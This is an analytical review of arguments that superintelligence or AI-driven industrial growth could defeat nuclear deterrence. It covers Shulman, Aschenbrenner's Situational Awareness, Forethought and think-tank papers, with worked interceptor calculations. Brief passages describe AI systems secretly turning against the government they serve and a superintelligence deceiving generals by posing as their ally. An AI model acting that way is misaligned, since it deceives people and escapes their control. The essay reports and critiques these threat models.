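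But the attacker doesn't have to solve every case. Trucks keep mostly to roads, and their speed is limited. If each of the ten trucks could have reached only two of the positions in the second picture, at most 1,024 matchings remain, and a laptop could check them all. Lin makes the general point that the proofs concern the worst possible battlefield, and that a designer who knows the terrain may be able to show that it won't occur. But a hider can try to create the hard cases, for example by sending out trucks in groups or having them cross paths under cover. The broader claim in *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online post, that complexity theory sets no practical bound on what AI can do is therefore too strong for this problem.

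Lin's other way around intractability is to accept an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. This is less useful in a splendid first strike than in an ordinary battle, because an attacker who correctly identifies nine trucks out of ten may still lose a city. An attacker with enough weapons, however, could hit every truck without working out which ones are real. At three warheads each, a hundred real and fake launchers would take 300 of the roughly 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed. A thousand would take 3,000, which is more than it has deployed but less than its whole stockpile. The price of a convincing decoy may therefore matter more than the difficulty of the computation.

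Assumptions about what is hard to compute can also turn out to be wrong, and advances in algorithms in 2026 are relevant to some of them. But a new method that only saved time on problems computers could already solve reasonably quickly would leave NP-hard problems as hard as before. Algorithms also can't make up for missing information, so they can't distinguish a decoy from a real launcher if both produce identical readings.

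### AI that helps the hider

Geist's argument about deception starts from that lack of information. He expects states to build "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that help a military mislead the enemy's sensors and analysts. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the defender, because the defender knows its own launchers better than the attacker does. It can simulate an attack on them, see which camouflage or decoys work best, and keep the results secret, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what the defender will do. Lin compares this with earlier contests. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew them low and used jamming and chaff (strips of material that clutter a radar screen), and when missile defences appeared, the other side added decoys and extra warheads.

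Machine learning gives the hider some new options. Geist and Lohn had already described how an enemy could choose its peacetime behaviour so that an AI system learns the wrong patterns. For example, a missile unit might use the same few roads in every exercise and avoid them in a war. They also cited experiments in which an AI system misidentified an image after changes too small for a person to see.

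Press acknowledged that people could fool early AI systems, but pointed out that machine learning is especially good at finding faint patterns in noise and improves with more data. He also thought that sceptics tend to examine one sensor at a time, while the United States searches with many. A fake truck that fools a camera might not fool a seismic sensor or someone listening for its radio. Decoys appeal in large part because they are cheap, and making one that fools every sensor would cost more.

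How well Geist's argument holds up against superintelligence depends on the kind of deception. If one side's AI were far better, it might see through camouflage that the other side had tested thoroughly, or notice habits that the missile crews didn't know they had. The Subversionists of 2017 likewise expected a superintelligence to be hard to trick, but Geist, as *New Scientist*'s reviewer read him, thought subterfuge can make even the smartest agent stupid. He is right about some tricks. If a government moves its missiles at random among identical shelters, their past movements contain no pattern to learn, so an attacker would have to watch the moves as they happened or steal the records of where the missiles went.

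Geist has since written about superintelligence by name, in a 2025 paper on what even superintelligent computers can't do, which appears in RAND's list of his publications (*Edward Geist*). He also worked on *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which advises the American military to look for ways to use AI for deception.

Both sides of this debate recognize that a state using deception to hide its nuclear forces can't be sure it is working. Press says that even people who doubt that AI can find nuclear forces accept that it will make the operators of those forces less confident. Geist and Lohn thought this was already happening in Russia. Around 2000, Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, apparently because its leaders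 feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile ones. As a result, Russia came to depend more on launching before an attack could land.

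## 2023 to 2025: the argument that automated industry would overwhelm nuclear arsenals

Decoys protect missile launchers largely because an attacker has a limited number of weapons. From 2023, several writers on AI argued that this limit could disappear. In their scenario, AI would run robots, the robots would build factories and more robots, and eventually one country could have so much equipment that a rival could no longer protect itself with nuclear weapons. Such runaway growth in physical output is usually called an industrial explosion. The argument doesn't depend on a new sensor or any other single invention.

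Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has strongly influenced how people in AI imagine the future, made the case in two sets of long interviews. The first was on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. The second began a year later with Rob Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

### How robots would build more robots

A country that adds factories without adding workers gets less and less from each new one, because too few people are left to run it. Shulman begins by arguing that this limit would disappear once AI can do the thinking and robots can do the manual work. The whole industrial system could then copy itself, and the most important number would be its doubling time, which is how long it takes to produce another set of everything in it.

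Shulman expected people to do most of the physical work at first. Someone with no training could wear a smartphone on a headset and follow the instructions of an AI that saw what they saw. Car plants would convert to making robots, much as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. Factories make more than 60 million cars a year but only a few hundred thousand industrial robots, and Shulman estimated that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year. A billion robots at 90 kilograms each would weigh about as much as 60 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each, although he acknowledged that high-end robots cost more per kilogram.

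Shulman thought that in less than a year the robots could be doing more physical work than all humans combined, and that their number would then double every few months. A company normally spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years, but an industry that doubles every year has to build a whole factory for this year's output, which raises its capital costs roughly tenfold. He expected mass production, better designs and the disappearance of most wages to offset the increase.

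By 2024 Shulman was describing even faster growth. The best solar panels already generate, in under a year, as much energy as it took to make them, and their price has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1. He thought that after roughly another tenfold improvement, energy production could double in a month. To show that physics allows this, he pointed to cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight and can double in as little as 12 hours. Wiblin objected that larger, more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, and that a chip-making economy is very complex. Shulman replied that large animals are slow mainly because food is scarce and each one must learn everything for itself. Farm chickens with unlimited feed grow enormous in six weeks, and engineers can copy a trained AI in full onto every new machine.

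### From factories to disarmament

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman said that a major power left out of this expansion "would be helpless" before one that had gone through it. In 2024 he applied the idea to nuclear weapons, telling Wiblin that a country with vastly more equipment could have "thousands, tens of thousands of interceptors" for each missile its rival could launch. Aschenbrenner used a similar figure that year. Shulman said the country could also send thousands of tiny drones behind the rival's lines to find and sabotage its nuclear weapons. The drones would steer themselves, so jamming their radio links would not stop them.

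Shulman said it "might be no contest" against a country one or two years behind. He meant that the leader could disable the rival's military without suffering or causing many casualties, which would amount to both a disarming capability and invulnerability. This is a stronger claim than saying the leader would come out of a nuclear war in better shape.

Shulman thought it more likely than not that the economic transition would happen, or at least clearly begin, within 20 years. He did not estimate the probability that deterrence would fail. In the second part of the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the threat to nuclear deterrence would arise at about the time AI could automate AI research. That timing is more plausible for improved hacking or analysis than for a vast stock of interceptors, which would still have to be built. The leader would also need its machines to obey. Shulman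 described a government that gives an order to its automated military and finds that nothing happens, because the AI systems have secretly turned against it.

The value of a one- or two-year lead depends heavily on how quickly output doubles. If output doubles every month, a one-year lead multiplies the leader's output by 4,096, and a two-year lead multiplies it by nearly 17 million. If output doubles every year, the same leads multiply it by two and four. Russia already deters the United States, which has a far larger economy, so a further fourfold increase in quantity would probably not be decisive.

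Shulman's argument rested on superior technology as well as quantity. He noted that in the 1991 Gulf War, a technological advantage of a few decades helped the American-led coalition inflict hundreds of casualties or more for each one it suffered. Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, treated the economics more systematically in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The paper considers whether the leading country could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone.

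When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to rise after AGI, because a country could spend its output on more AI and robot labour, which would then produce more output. The simplest version of this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one country starts at twice the size of its rival and they don't trade. By the time the larger one has grown fiftyfold, the smaller one has not quite doubled, and the larger one produces about 98% of their combined output. In practice, both would run into limits on resources long before the formula reached infinity.

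Trade makes it harder to pull ahead, because the countries left behind can pool their economies. Forethought therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose roughly eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half. Cutting off foreign suppliers might temporarily reduce a country's output to a third of its previous level, but if output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

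Forethought was least sure about how quickly technology would spread. Copying is easier than inventing, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a lot by directing workers in German factories, for example, but the first self-copying robots would then be scattered around the world. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made Americans richer. A reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected leaks to dwindle anyway, since no human employees would know the important secrets once AI systems did all the research. Forethought tentatively concluded that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading.

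The leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that collected even a little of the rest would have far more energy than anyone confined to the planet. Shulman made the same point about space and the open ocean, and thought leaders might have fewer moral qualms about outgrowing a rival than disarming it.

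A larger economy does not by itself remove a rival's warheads, and North Korea has kept its weapons despite its rivals' far larger economies. Forethought's analysis excludes military dominance and the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Reaching Shulman's conclusion from Forethought's requires showing how a huge economy would protect itself from a nuclear attack.

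### An illustrative missile shield

An example with invented numbers shows how much sooner a country could build enough interceptors if production doubled each year. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and launches each with ten decoys, so the defence faces 11,000 objects. The leading country can't distinguish warheads from decoys and wants four interceptors for each object, or 44,000 in total. If it makes 1,000 interceptors in the first year and doubles production each year, it has 31,000 after five years and reaches 44,000 about five months later. At a constant 1,000 a year, it would need 44 years.

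If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target, and the chances are independent, a warhead gets past all four with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. About eight of the 1,000 would arrive. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Interceptors | Time to build them | Warheads that arrive, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 44,000 | 5.4 years | 8 |
| Eight interceptors per object instead of four | 88,000 | 6.4 years | 0.07 |
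| Sensors never pick up one warhead in 20 | 44,000 | 5.4 years | 58 |
| Sensors identify every decoy | 4,000 | 2.3 years | 8 |
| Sabotage first disables 90% of the warheads and their decoys | 4,400 | 2.4 years | 0.8 |
| Rival adds 200 warheads a year, with decoys | about 102,000 | 6.6 years | 19 |
| Rival doubles its warheads and decoys every year | never enough | never | more than 90% of them |

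Eight nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the leader, but if production doubles every year, one more year of building reduces the expected number to almost zero. This is the most persuasive part of the industrial argument. The sabotage case also strengthens the argument, because Shulman imagined drones and interceptors working together, each making the other's task easier.

Correlated failures are a much bigger problem, because adding interceptors does not solve them. If the sensors miss 50 warheads, those 50 arrive even if the leader has a million interceptors. If there is a 10% chance that the rival has found a software flaw shared by all the interceptors, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 warheads arrive. Shulman could reply that a superintelligence would design several independent kinds of sensor and interceptor. That would help, but they would still have to work the first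 time.

The rival's own buildup matters even more. If the rival doubles its arsenal every year, the leader never has more than one interceptor for every 11 objects. The rival could do nearly as well by doubling only its decoys, if its missiles could carry them all. But adding 200 warheads a year delays the leader by little more than a year.

Starting with 100 interceptors a year instead of 1,000 would delay the leader by only a little over three years if output doubles annually. Building 10,000 interceptors for each of 1,000 missiles, the top of Shulman's range, would take 13 years with annual doubling but only about 17 months with monthly doubling. All these figures hold only if every interceptor is in range and has time to reach its target, which is itself a hard engineering problem.

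### How fast industry could double

Even annual doubling would be far faster than current growth, which doubles the world economy about every 15 years. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The best evidence against them comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder used standard input-output tables for American industry, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast they could all expand together if labour were free. He estimated that they could double about once a year. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed why this rate might hold even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

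This is stronger evidence than the payback time of one robot or solar panel. A robot factory also needs steel, chips and electricity, and the slowest of these can hold up the rest. But the tables cannot show when robots will be able to do all the manual work. A growth rate for the whole economy also may not apply to interceptors, which need testing against realistic targets.

Doubling every month or every week is much more speculative. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and describe three phases of growth: human workers directed by AI, self-copying machines, and atomically precise manufacturing. The last is the nanotechnology Drexler proposed, which may not be feasible. Shulman preferred not to rely on it, and thought ordinary robotics could reach doubling times of months. Forethought has also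 given a more cautious estimate that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AGI, though it later added that growth could be faster if a burst of progress in AI software came first.

Wiblin asked whether regulation would slow this down, as it has slowed nuclear power. Shulman replied that a few permissive places, such as the United Arab Emirates, could allow construction and become vastly richer, and other countries would then fear falling behind militarily. Nuclear power did not create the same pressure, because no country became helpless by building too few plants. He accepted that the great powers might agree to slow down together, but thought anyone who expected this had to explain how governments would enforce such a far-reaching deal.

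Annual doubling looks plausible if capable robots arrive, but it gives the leader only a small advantage for each year it is ahead. Monthly doubling would make Shulman's claim about a one-year lead much stronger, and in the illustrative example it would produce the 44,000 interceptors in nine months. The evidence that industry could double this quickly is mostly that living things can multiply at similar rates.

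### What rivals would do in the meantime

An industrial explosion would be hard to hide because satellites would show the new factories, mines and power stations. At one doubling a year, the leader in the example would need more than five years, and its rival would still have a working deterrent during that time. The rival could build decoys, steal the technology, or threaten to attack the leader's data centres and factories. Wiblin pointed out that a rival might regard another bloc's growth almost as a hostile act.

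The warning might be of limited use to a rival. A factory that makes household robots could later make weapons, and Shulman expected military production to follow quickly once the industry existed. In the example, the leader builds about two-thirds of its interceptors in the last 17 months, so a rival that waited for proof of a missile shield could lose most of its time to respond. The rival would also struggle to decide when to act, because no single factory would justify a nuclear war and the leader might be building on its own land or in international waters.

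Speed would make this worse. Shulman compared the fastest version to fitting the whole Industrial Revolution into one election cycle. Nikita Lalwani, who is otherwise doubtful that AI will end deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". But governments on both sides would be slow to act, including the one that had to trust an untested shield.

Davidson and MacAskill consider whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country developed AGI first. If China, for example, were a year behind in AI but much quicker to build factories, it would resemble the rival in the last row of the table, whose arsenal grows as fast as the leader's defenses.

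Shulman did not recommend racing to disarm anyone. He thought each bloc would fear being helpless more than it would value having its rivals at its mercy, so all of them could gain from a deal as long as nobody knew who would win. His first choice was an international agreement on the pace of AI progress. His second was a race in which the leader was far enough ahead to take its time over safety. He thought a close race between companies might be the worst outcome. He also said a country with a lead of a year or two could put off building robot armies because it would still have time to build them later. Waiting would make the world safer but also give the rival more time to adapt.

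### Whether abundance helps the attacker

In Shulman's scenario, only one side has the abundance. If the technology spreads, as Forethought thinks it might, both sides will have far more weapons and defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied such cases in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They measured how easy an attack is as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker could expect a given degree of success, so a higher number means an easier attack.

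In their models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. When both have few resources, the attacker can use any extra ones to exploit gaps in the defence, but those gaps disappear once the defender has enough to cover everything. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can walk around the half-wall. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 exploited a similar gap in the Maginot Line, whose fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border.

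Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this pattern might apply to defence against drone swarms, which matters for Shulman's saboteurs. At first, a few thousand tiny drones could probably get into a missile base with ordinary fences and guards. If the base's owner could later make drones by the million too, it could watch every approach, and the attacker would gain much less from sending more. Drones would protect submarines less, because submarines cannot surround themselves with guards without revealing their location.

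They did not expect missile defence to follow the same pattern. The illustrative example suggests one reason, which is that an interceptor can stop at most one object, while a wall can stop many invaders. If both countries double everything, the leader still has four interceptors per object and stops more than 99% of the warheads. But 16 warheads now arrive instead of eight, and the leader's cities are no harder to destroy. Equal growth therefore helps the retaliating country.

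Cost also favours the rival. In the example, the leader needs 44 interceptors for each warhead and its ten decoys. If one interceptor cost as much as a warhead and its decoys together, the rival could keep up by spending one forty-fourth as much as the leader. General Kent found a similar disadvantage for the defence in the 1960s. Sensors that identified every decoy would cut the number of interceptors needed from 44 to four, which would help the leader far more than a slight improvement in each interceptor's accuracy.

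Shulman would answer that he was describing a rival that had missed the expansion altogether. If the rival's arsenal stays the same size, a military budget that keeps doubling will eventually overcome any cost ratio. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, which takes more than five years if industry doubles annually and less than six months if it doubles monthly. But the rival can prevent this if it keeps adding warheads and decoys faster than the leader can afford to add interceptors, which doesn't require matching the leader's whole economy. It can start as soon as it sees the leader building the factories.

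## 2024: Situational Awareness says the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, lists several ways superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrents: Shulman's two mechanisms (vast numbers of interceptors and tiny drones), better sensors, and inventions nobody has thought of yet. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and the company had fired him that spring. The essay argues that AGI by 2027 is plausible, that superintelligence would soon follow, and that the United States must get there well before China. Only three paragraphs deal with defeating nuclear deterrents, but they contain the claim that later writers most often quote or dispute.

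### The four mechanisms

Aschenbrenner began by arguing that better sensor networks, and better analysis of their data, could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines now in service. He didn't specify the kind of sensor or its range, so it is unclear whether the leader would need new hardware across an ocean or only better software. He was more definite about the submarines when he talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, saying, "You can find them." He has a point about current submarines, because a new class takes a decade or more to design and build. A rival could not replace its fleet during a two-year race, though it could keep more boats at sea or change where they patrol.

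His second mechanism was millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would slip behind enemy lines, find and sabotage the rival's nuclear forces, and "decapitate" them, which in nuclear strategy means killing the leaders or cutting the communications that would order retaliation. In the interview, he described the drones as mosquito-sized and said they would take out the submarines too, but did not explain how they would reach a submarine under water.

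Small drones also have small batteries. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, weighs about as much as a mouse and flies for roughly 25 minutes, so something larger would have to carry such machines most of the way to a missile base deep inside Russia. Ukraine got around this problem in June 2025 by hiding bigger drones in trucks and driving them close to Russian bomber bases. Later that month, Israeli agents launched drones from inside Iran at its air defences and missile launchers. Both attacks came after Aschenbrenner wrote, and they are the best evidence so far for his second mechanism. But the Russian bombers were parked in the open, and Iran kept firing missiles for 12 days.

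Third, he expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence dramatically. If robots were also building robot factories, the leader could have thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. It is hard to see how this could happen within a lead of a couple of years, given his own growth figures. He thought growth in the tens of percent a year was plausible, but at 50% a year, a two-year head start makes an economy only 2.25 times as large as an otherwise identical rival's. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles. A thousand for each of Russia's 324 land-based missiles would be 324,000, more than 7,000 times as many. Governments can expand one industry much faster than the whole economy, as the United States did with aircraft in the Second World War, but this would still be an enormous expansion.

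Finally, Aschenbrenner mentioned entirely new science, with "remotely deactivating all the nukes" as his example. Like Bostrom, he appealed to unknown inventions, and he named no physical effect that could do it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) think he could be right but are unsure. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, they point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

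The list is more convincing if the leader needs only one of these mechanisms than if it needs several. If any one of the four would be enough, and each independently had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 76%. But sensors only find weapons, drones might miss some, and interceptors have to stop whatever is left. If the leader has to find the submarines, disable the launchers and stop the remaining warheads, and each step has a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is 34%. Aschenbrenner wrote as though each mechanism made the case stronger, which is true only if the mechanisms are alternatives.

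### From "likely" to "no contest"

Aschenbrenner wrote that "it seems likely" the advantage would be enough to take out a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, but he did not give a probability. A few sentences later, he wrote that "it would simply be no contest" and that the leading side could destroy the rival's military power without significant casualties. In between, he described what new technology "could" do, which does not justify the stronger wording.

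The size of the lead he thought necessary also varied:

| Lead or condition | Expected result | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| One to three years | An advantage as decisive as the coalition's over Iraq in 1991 | "could mean" |
| A couple of years | Complete dominance | "would mean" |
| Months, after a rapid intelligence explosion | A decisive advantage | "it's plausible" |
| The first superintelligences alone, before wide deployment | A decisive advantage through hacking, smaller drone swarms or biological weapons | "perhaps" |
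| Two years, with robots and a 30-year technological lead (interview) | Drones that can destroy the rival's nuclear forces | "pretty confident" |

Just before the nuclear passage, Aschenbrenner conceded that "we don't know the limits of science" or the frictions that might slow everything down, but he argued that a decisive military advantage doesn't require godlike advances. This is a good argument about conventional war, where an army with somewhat better tanks, aircraft and sensors can win easily even if many of its attacks fail. But a disarming strike on Russia would have to work almost perfectly the first time. In the interview he admitted to "some uncertainty on how easy that decisive advantage will be", a caveat the essay doesn't include.

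Aschenbrenner also doubted that the United States would have the lead his argument requires. He thought American laboratories could be about two years ahead if they protected their secrets, but that on their current course they would let China steal the key algorithms, or even the finished AI. His prediction of "complete dominance" therefore assumed that one side would do much better in the race than he expected by default. Patel also doubted the two-year lead, because several people often invent the same thing at about the same time.

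### The Gulf War

The essay's main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, which Shulman also used. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a 20-to-30-year technological lead in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night. A superintelligence that compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade could produce a lead of that size in two or three years.

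The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a conventional battle. But the coalition faced no nuclear weapons and had time to prepare. It spent more than five months assembling its forces near Iraq and more than five weeks bombing before the ground attack began. A nuclear power that saw such preparations could threaten at any point to use its weapons.

The hunt for Iraq's mobile missiles, the part of the war most like a nuclear disarming strike, went badly. Iraq was still firing them in the last week. On 25 February one hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, almost a tenth of all the coalition's dead. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire because a timing error had built up in its software. If that missile had carried a nuclear warhead, it would have changed the outcome of the war.

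In the interview, Aschenbrenner also cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire, in which a few hundred Spaniards overcame a state of millions through disease, cunning and somewhat better technology. He suggested that an early superintelligence might similarly deceive opposing generals by pretending to be their ally. The comparison supports his view that a modest advantage in weapons can be enough to win when the other side is confused or divided, but the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, had no way to strike their attacker's homeland.

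### Iran's missile attacks

Aschenbrenner's more recent example was Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024. He wrote that Israeli, American and allied defences had intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. The 99% figure came from the Israeli military, and more than half of the 300 were slow drones. Only about 120 were ballistic missiles, the kind most relevant to a nuclear attack. US officials told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles failed at launch or crashed on the way, and that at least nine hit Israeli air bases. If the remaining 60 or so reached Israel, the defences stopped roughly 85% of them.

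Later attacks had similar results. In October 2024 Iran fired nearly 200 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed about 30 impacts at one air base. During the 12-day war of June 2025 Iran fired about 550. Israel's defence ministry reported intercepting 86%, and the missiles that got through killed about 30 people.

These rates are impressive for conventional missiles, and Israel doesn't try to stop those heading for empty ground. The same rates would be disastrous in a nuclear war. If Russia launched all 1,796 of its deployed warheads, about 18 would get past a defence that stopped 99%, and about 250 would get past one that stopped 86%. To have a 90% chance of stopping every warhead, the defence could miss no more than about one in 17,000, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently. Even if a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of the warheads, the defence could miss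 only about one in 1,700. Warheads from intercontinental missiles also arrive much faster than anything Iran fired at Israel.

The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran gives Aschenbrenner some support. Israel struck missile launchers on the ground while intercepting missiles in the air, much as he proposed, and said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Interceptors also ran short, a problem that robot factories would relieve. According to press reports, the United States fired 100 to 150 of its THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, perhaps a quarter of its stock. But Israel controlled the skies over Iran for most of the war and had agents inside the country, and dozens of missiles still hit populated areas. A superintelligence would have to do far better against a much larger country that can also hit back at the attacker's aircraft and bases.

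### Before the advantage arrives

If Aschenbrenner was right, the period just before a country gained this advantage would be very dangerous. In a footnote he predicted a limited window in which countries would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's superintelligence data centres, before the rival could turn its lead into missile defences or drone swarms. He told Patel that in this window the leader would have superintelligence but not yet robot armies, and might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres. He compared this to West Berlin around 1960, which American presidents protected by threatening full-scale nuclear war, and called it "a terrible option".

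Patel pointed out that a giant data centre stays in one place and a cruise missile could destroy it, while countries can hide nuclear weapons in submarines, bunkers and mountains. The leading country would therefore have to rely on deterrence to protect its data centre until it could neutralize its rivals' weapons. But a threat of retaliation is less likely to restrain a government that expects to be helpless in a year if it does nothing.

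Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to offer China a deal once it was clear they would win, rather than use their advantage for a surprise attack. The deal would include a promise not to interfere in China's affairs and a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits. He thought China would accept because it would know it could not win.

A negotiated settlement would require Chinese leaders to believe in the advantage, and some of the mechanisms in *Situational Awareness* are poorly suited to convincing them. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which stop working once the target knows about them. A missile shield is mostly public, but drones already hidden inside Chinese missile bases are covert, because China would search for them if Washington revealed them. Washington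 would have to choose between using such a weapon and keeping it secret, which makes it a poor basis for a settlement.

### How readers responded

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted the nuclear claim and went further. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he wrote that if AI progress was as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, a lead of a few years would be "massive overkill". Days later, in *The Leopold Model* (2024), he gave a 90% chance that a lead of a few months would be enough if superintelligence was real, which Aschenbrenner had called only plausible. He warned that his probabilities were neither precise nor strongly held. He presumed there was a point at which nuclear deterrents would break, but did not know where it was. He also expected a superintelligence to be able to disable or defend against nuclear weapons, though he could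 not say exactly how. His 90% estimate therefore reflects a general belief about what superintelligence can do and provides no new evidence about submarines or interceptors.

The same post reports an early objection from the writer Sam Harsimony, who thought that others would catch up quickly and that even a few years would be too short to build what a large military advantage requires. In Mowshowitz's summary, Harsimony considered disabling nuclear weapons in time "a pipe dream". Mowshowitz replied that unless someone stole the AI, the leader's effective lead would grow, and that with true superintelligence the leader would not need much time to build. They disagreed mostly about how long construction would take. Mowshowitz could be right that months are enough if the decisive weapon is software, but three of Aschenbrenner's four mechanisms need large quantities of hardware, and the fourth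 is unknown.

In August 2024, Trent Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind the forecast of AGI by 2027 in the national security publication Lawfare. Even if he is right, the nuclear argument could still hold at a later date. In March 2025, Goldstein and Salib described Aschenbrenner as one of the few people to have addressed nuclear deterrence explicitly. They mentioned only the sensors and drones from his list and treated his conclusion as a possibility to investigate.

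Pimpale gives the essay much of the credit for making decisive strategic advantage a background assumption in AI policy, and notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. That shows how widely the essay's view of a race had spread, but a politician can want to lead the world in AI without believing AI will defeat nuclear weapons.

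Pimpale revises the argument in two ways. The first is that AI systems like today's need long training, so progress from human level to strong superintelligence would probably take months or years. Several projects might advance at once, and none would have a large lead. Second, Pimpale expects the first decisive weapon to be something people can already foresee, since a state that could win with a known technology would not wait for an unknown one. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built them. On this view, the sensors and drones Aschenbrenner describes deserve much more attention than remote deactivation.

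Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a second post, argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming attack practical. Its standard of success differs from Aschenbrenner's. The attacker may suffer some damage, as long as the damage is not "unacceptable", but must disable the arsenals of all other nuclear states at the same time. Aschenbrenner had written about a single adversary and no significant casualties. If an American strike completely disarmed China, Russia would still have thousands of warheads and good reason to think it would be attacked next.

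By 2026 readers could check some of the essay's forecasts against events. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government takeover of the leading laboratories depends on the military stakes being decisive. Aschenbrenner's success in forecasting computing trends is a reason to take his timeline seriously, but the nuclear claim depends more on how governments behave, including whether a threatened rival would wait while the leader built its drones and interceptors.

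## 2025: policy papers and think tanks on wonder weapons and dominance

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Some policy researchers then assumed that Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons was true and worked out the consequences, while others listed it among the dangers governments should prepare for. Over time they worded the claim more cautiously, but the evidence for it hardly changed.

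### The claim as an assumption

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a race, they say, must believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. In their view, that could happen only under two conditions. First, military capability must leap ahead very suddenly, because a gradual improvement would give rivals time to build superintelligence themselves or to stop the leader. Second, superintelligence must undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

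Katzke and Futerman said they assumed these conditions and did not argue for them. Their source for the nuclear condition is Aschenbrenner, so anyone who cites *The Manhattan Trap* as evidence that deterrence would fail is citing him secondhand.

The rest of their case depends on the assumption. If China and Russia expected American superintelligence to neutralize their nuclear deterrents, they would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before it was finished. They might choose a limited attack and hope that the United States would not respond with full nuclear retaliation. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

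Katzke and Futerman concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to, so reliable inspections might be enough to prevent a race. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The result is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Later versions of the model add destabilizing weapons and pre-emptive strikes. Both analyses assume that a disarming weapon is possible, so they cannot be used to determine whether it is.

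The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* also implies that if second-strike forces would survive superintelligence, the United States has much less reason to race and China has much less reason to bomb American data centres.

### RAND's wonder weapon

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper on problems that AGI might create. A month later, Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025). The first problem was that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon". The others were a broader shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race to build AGI.

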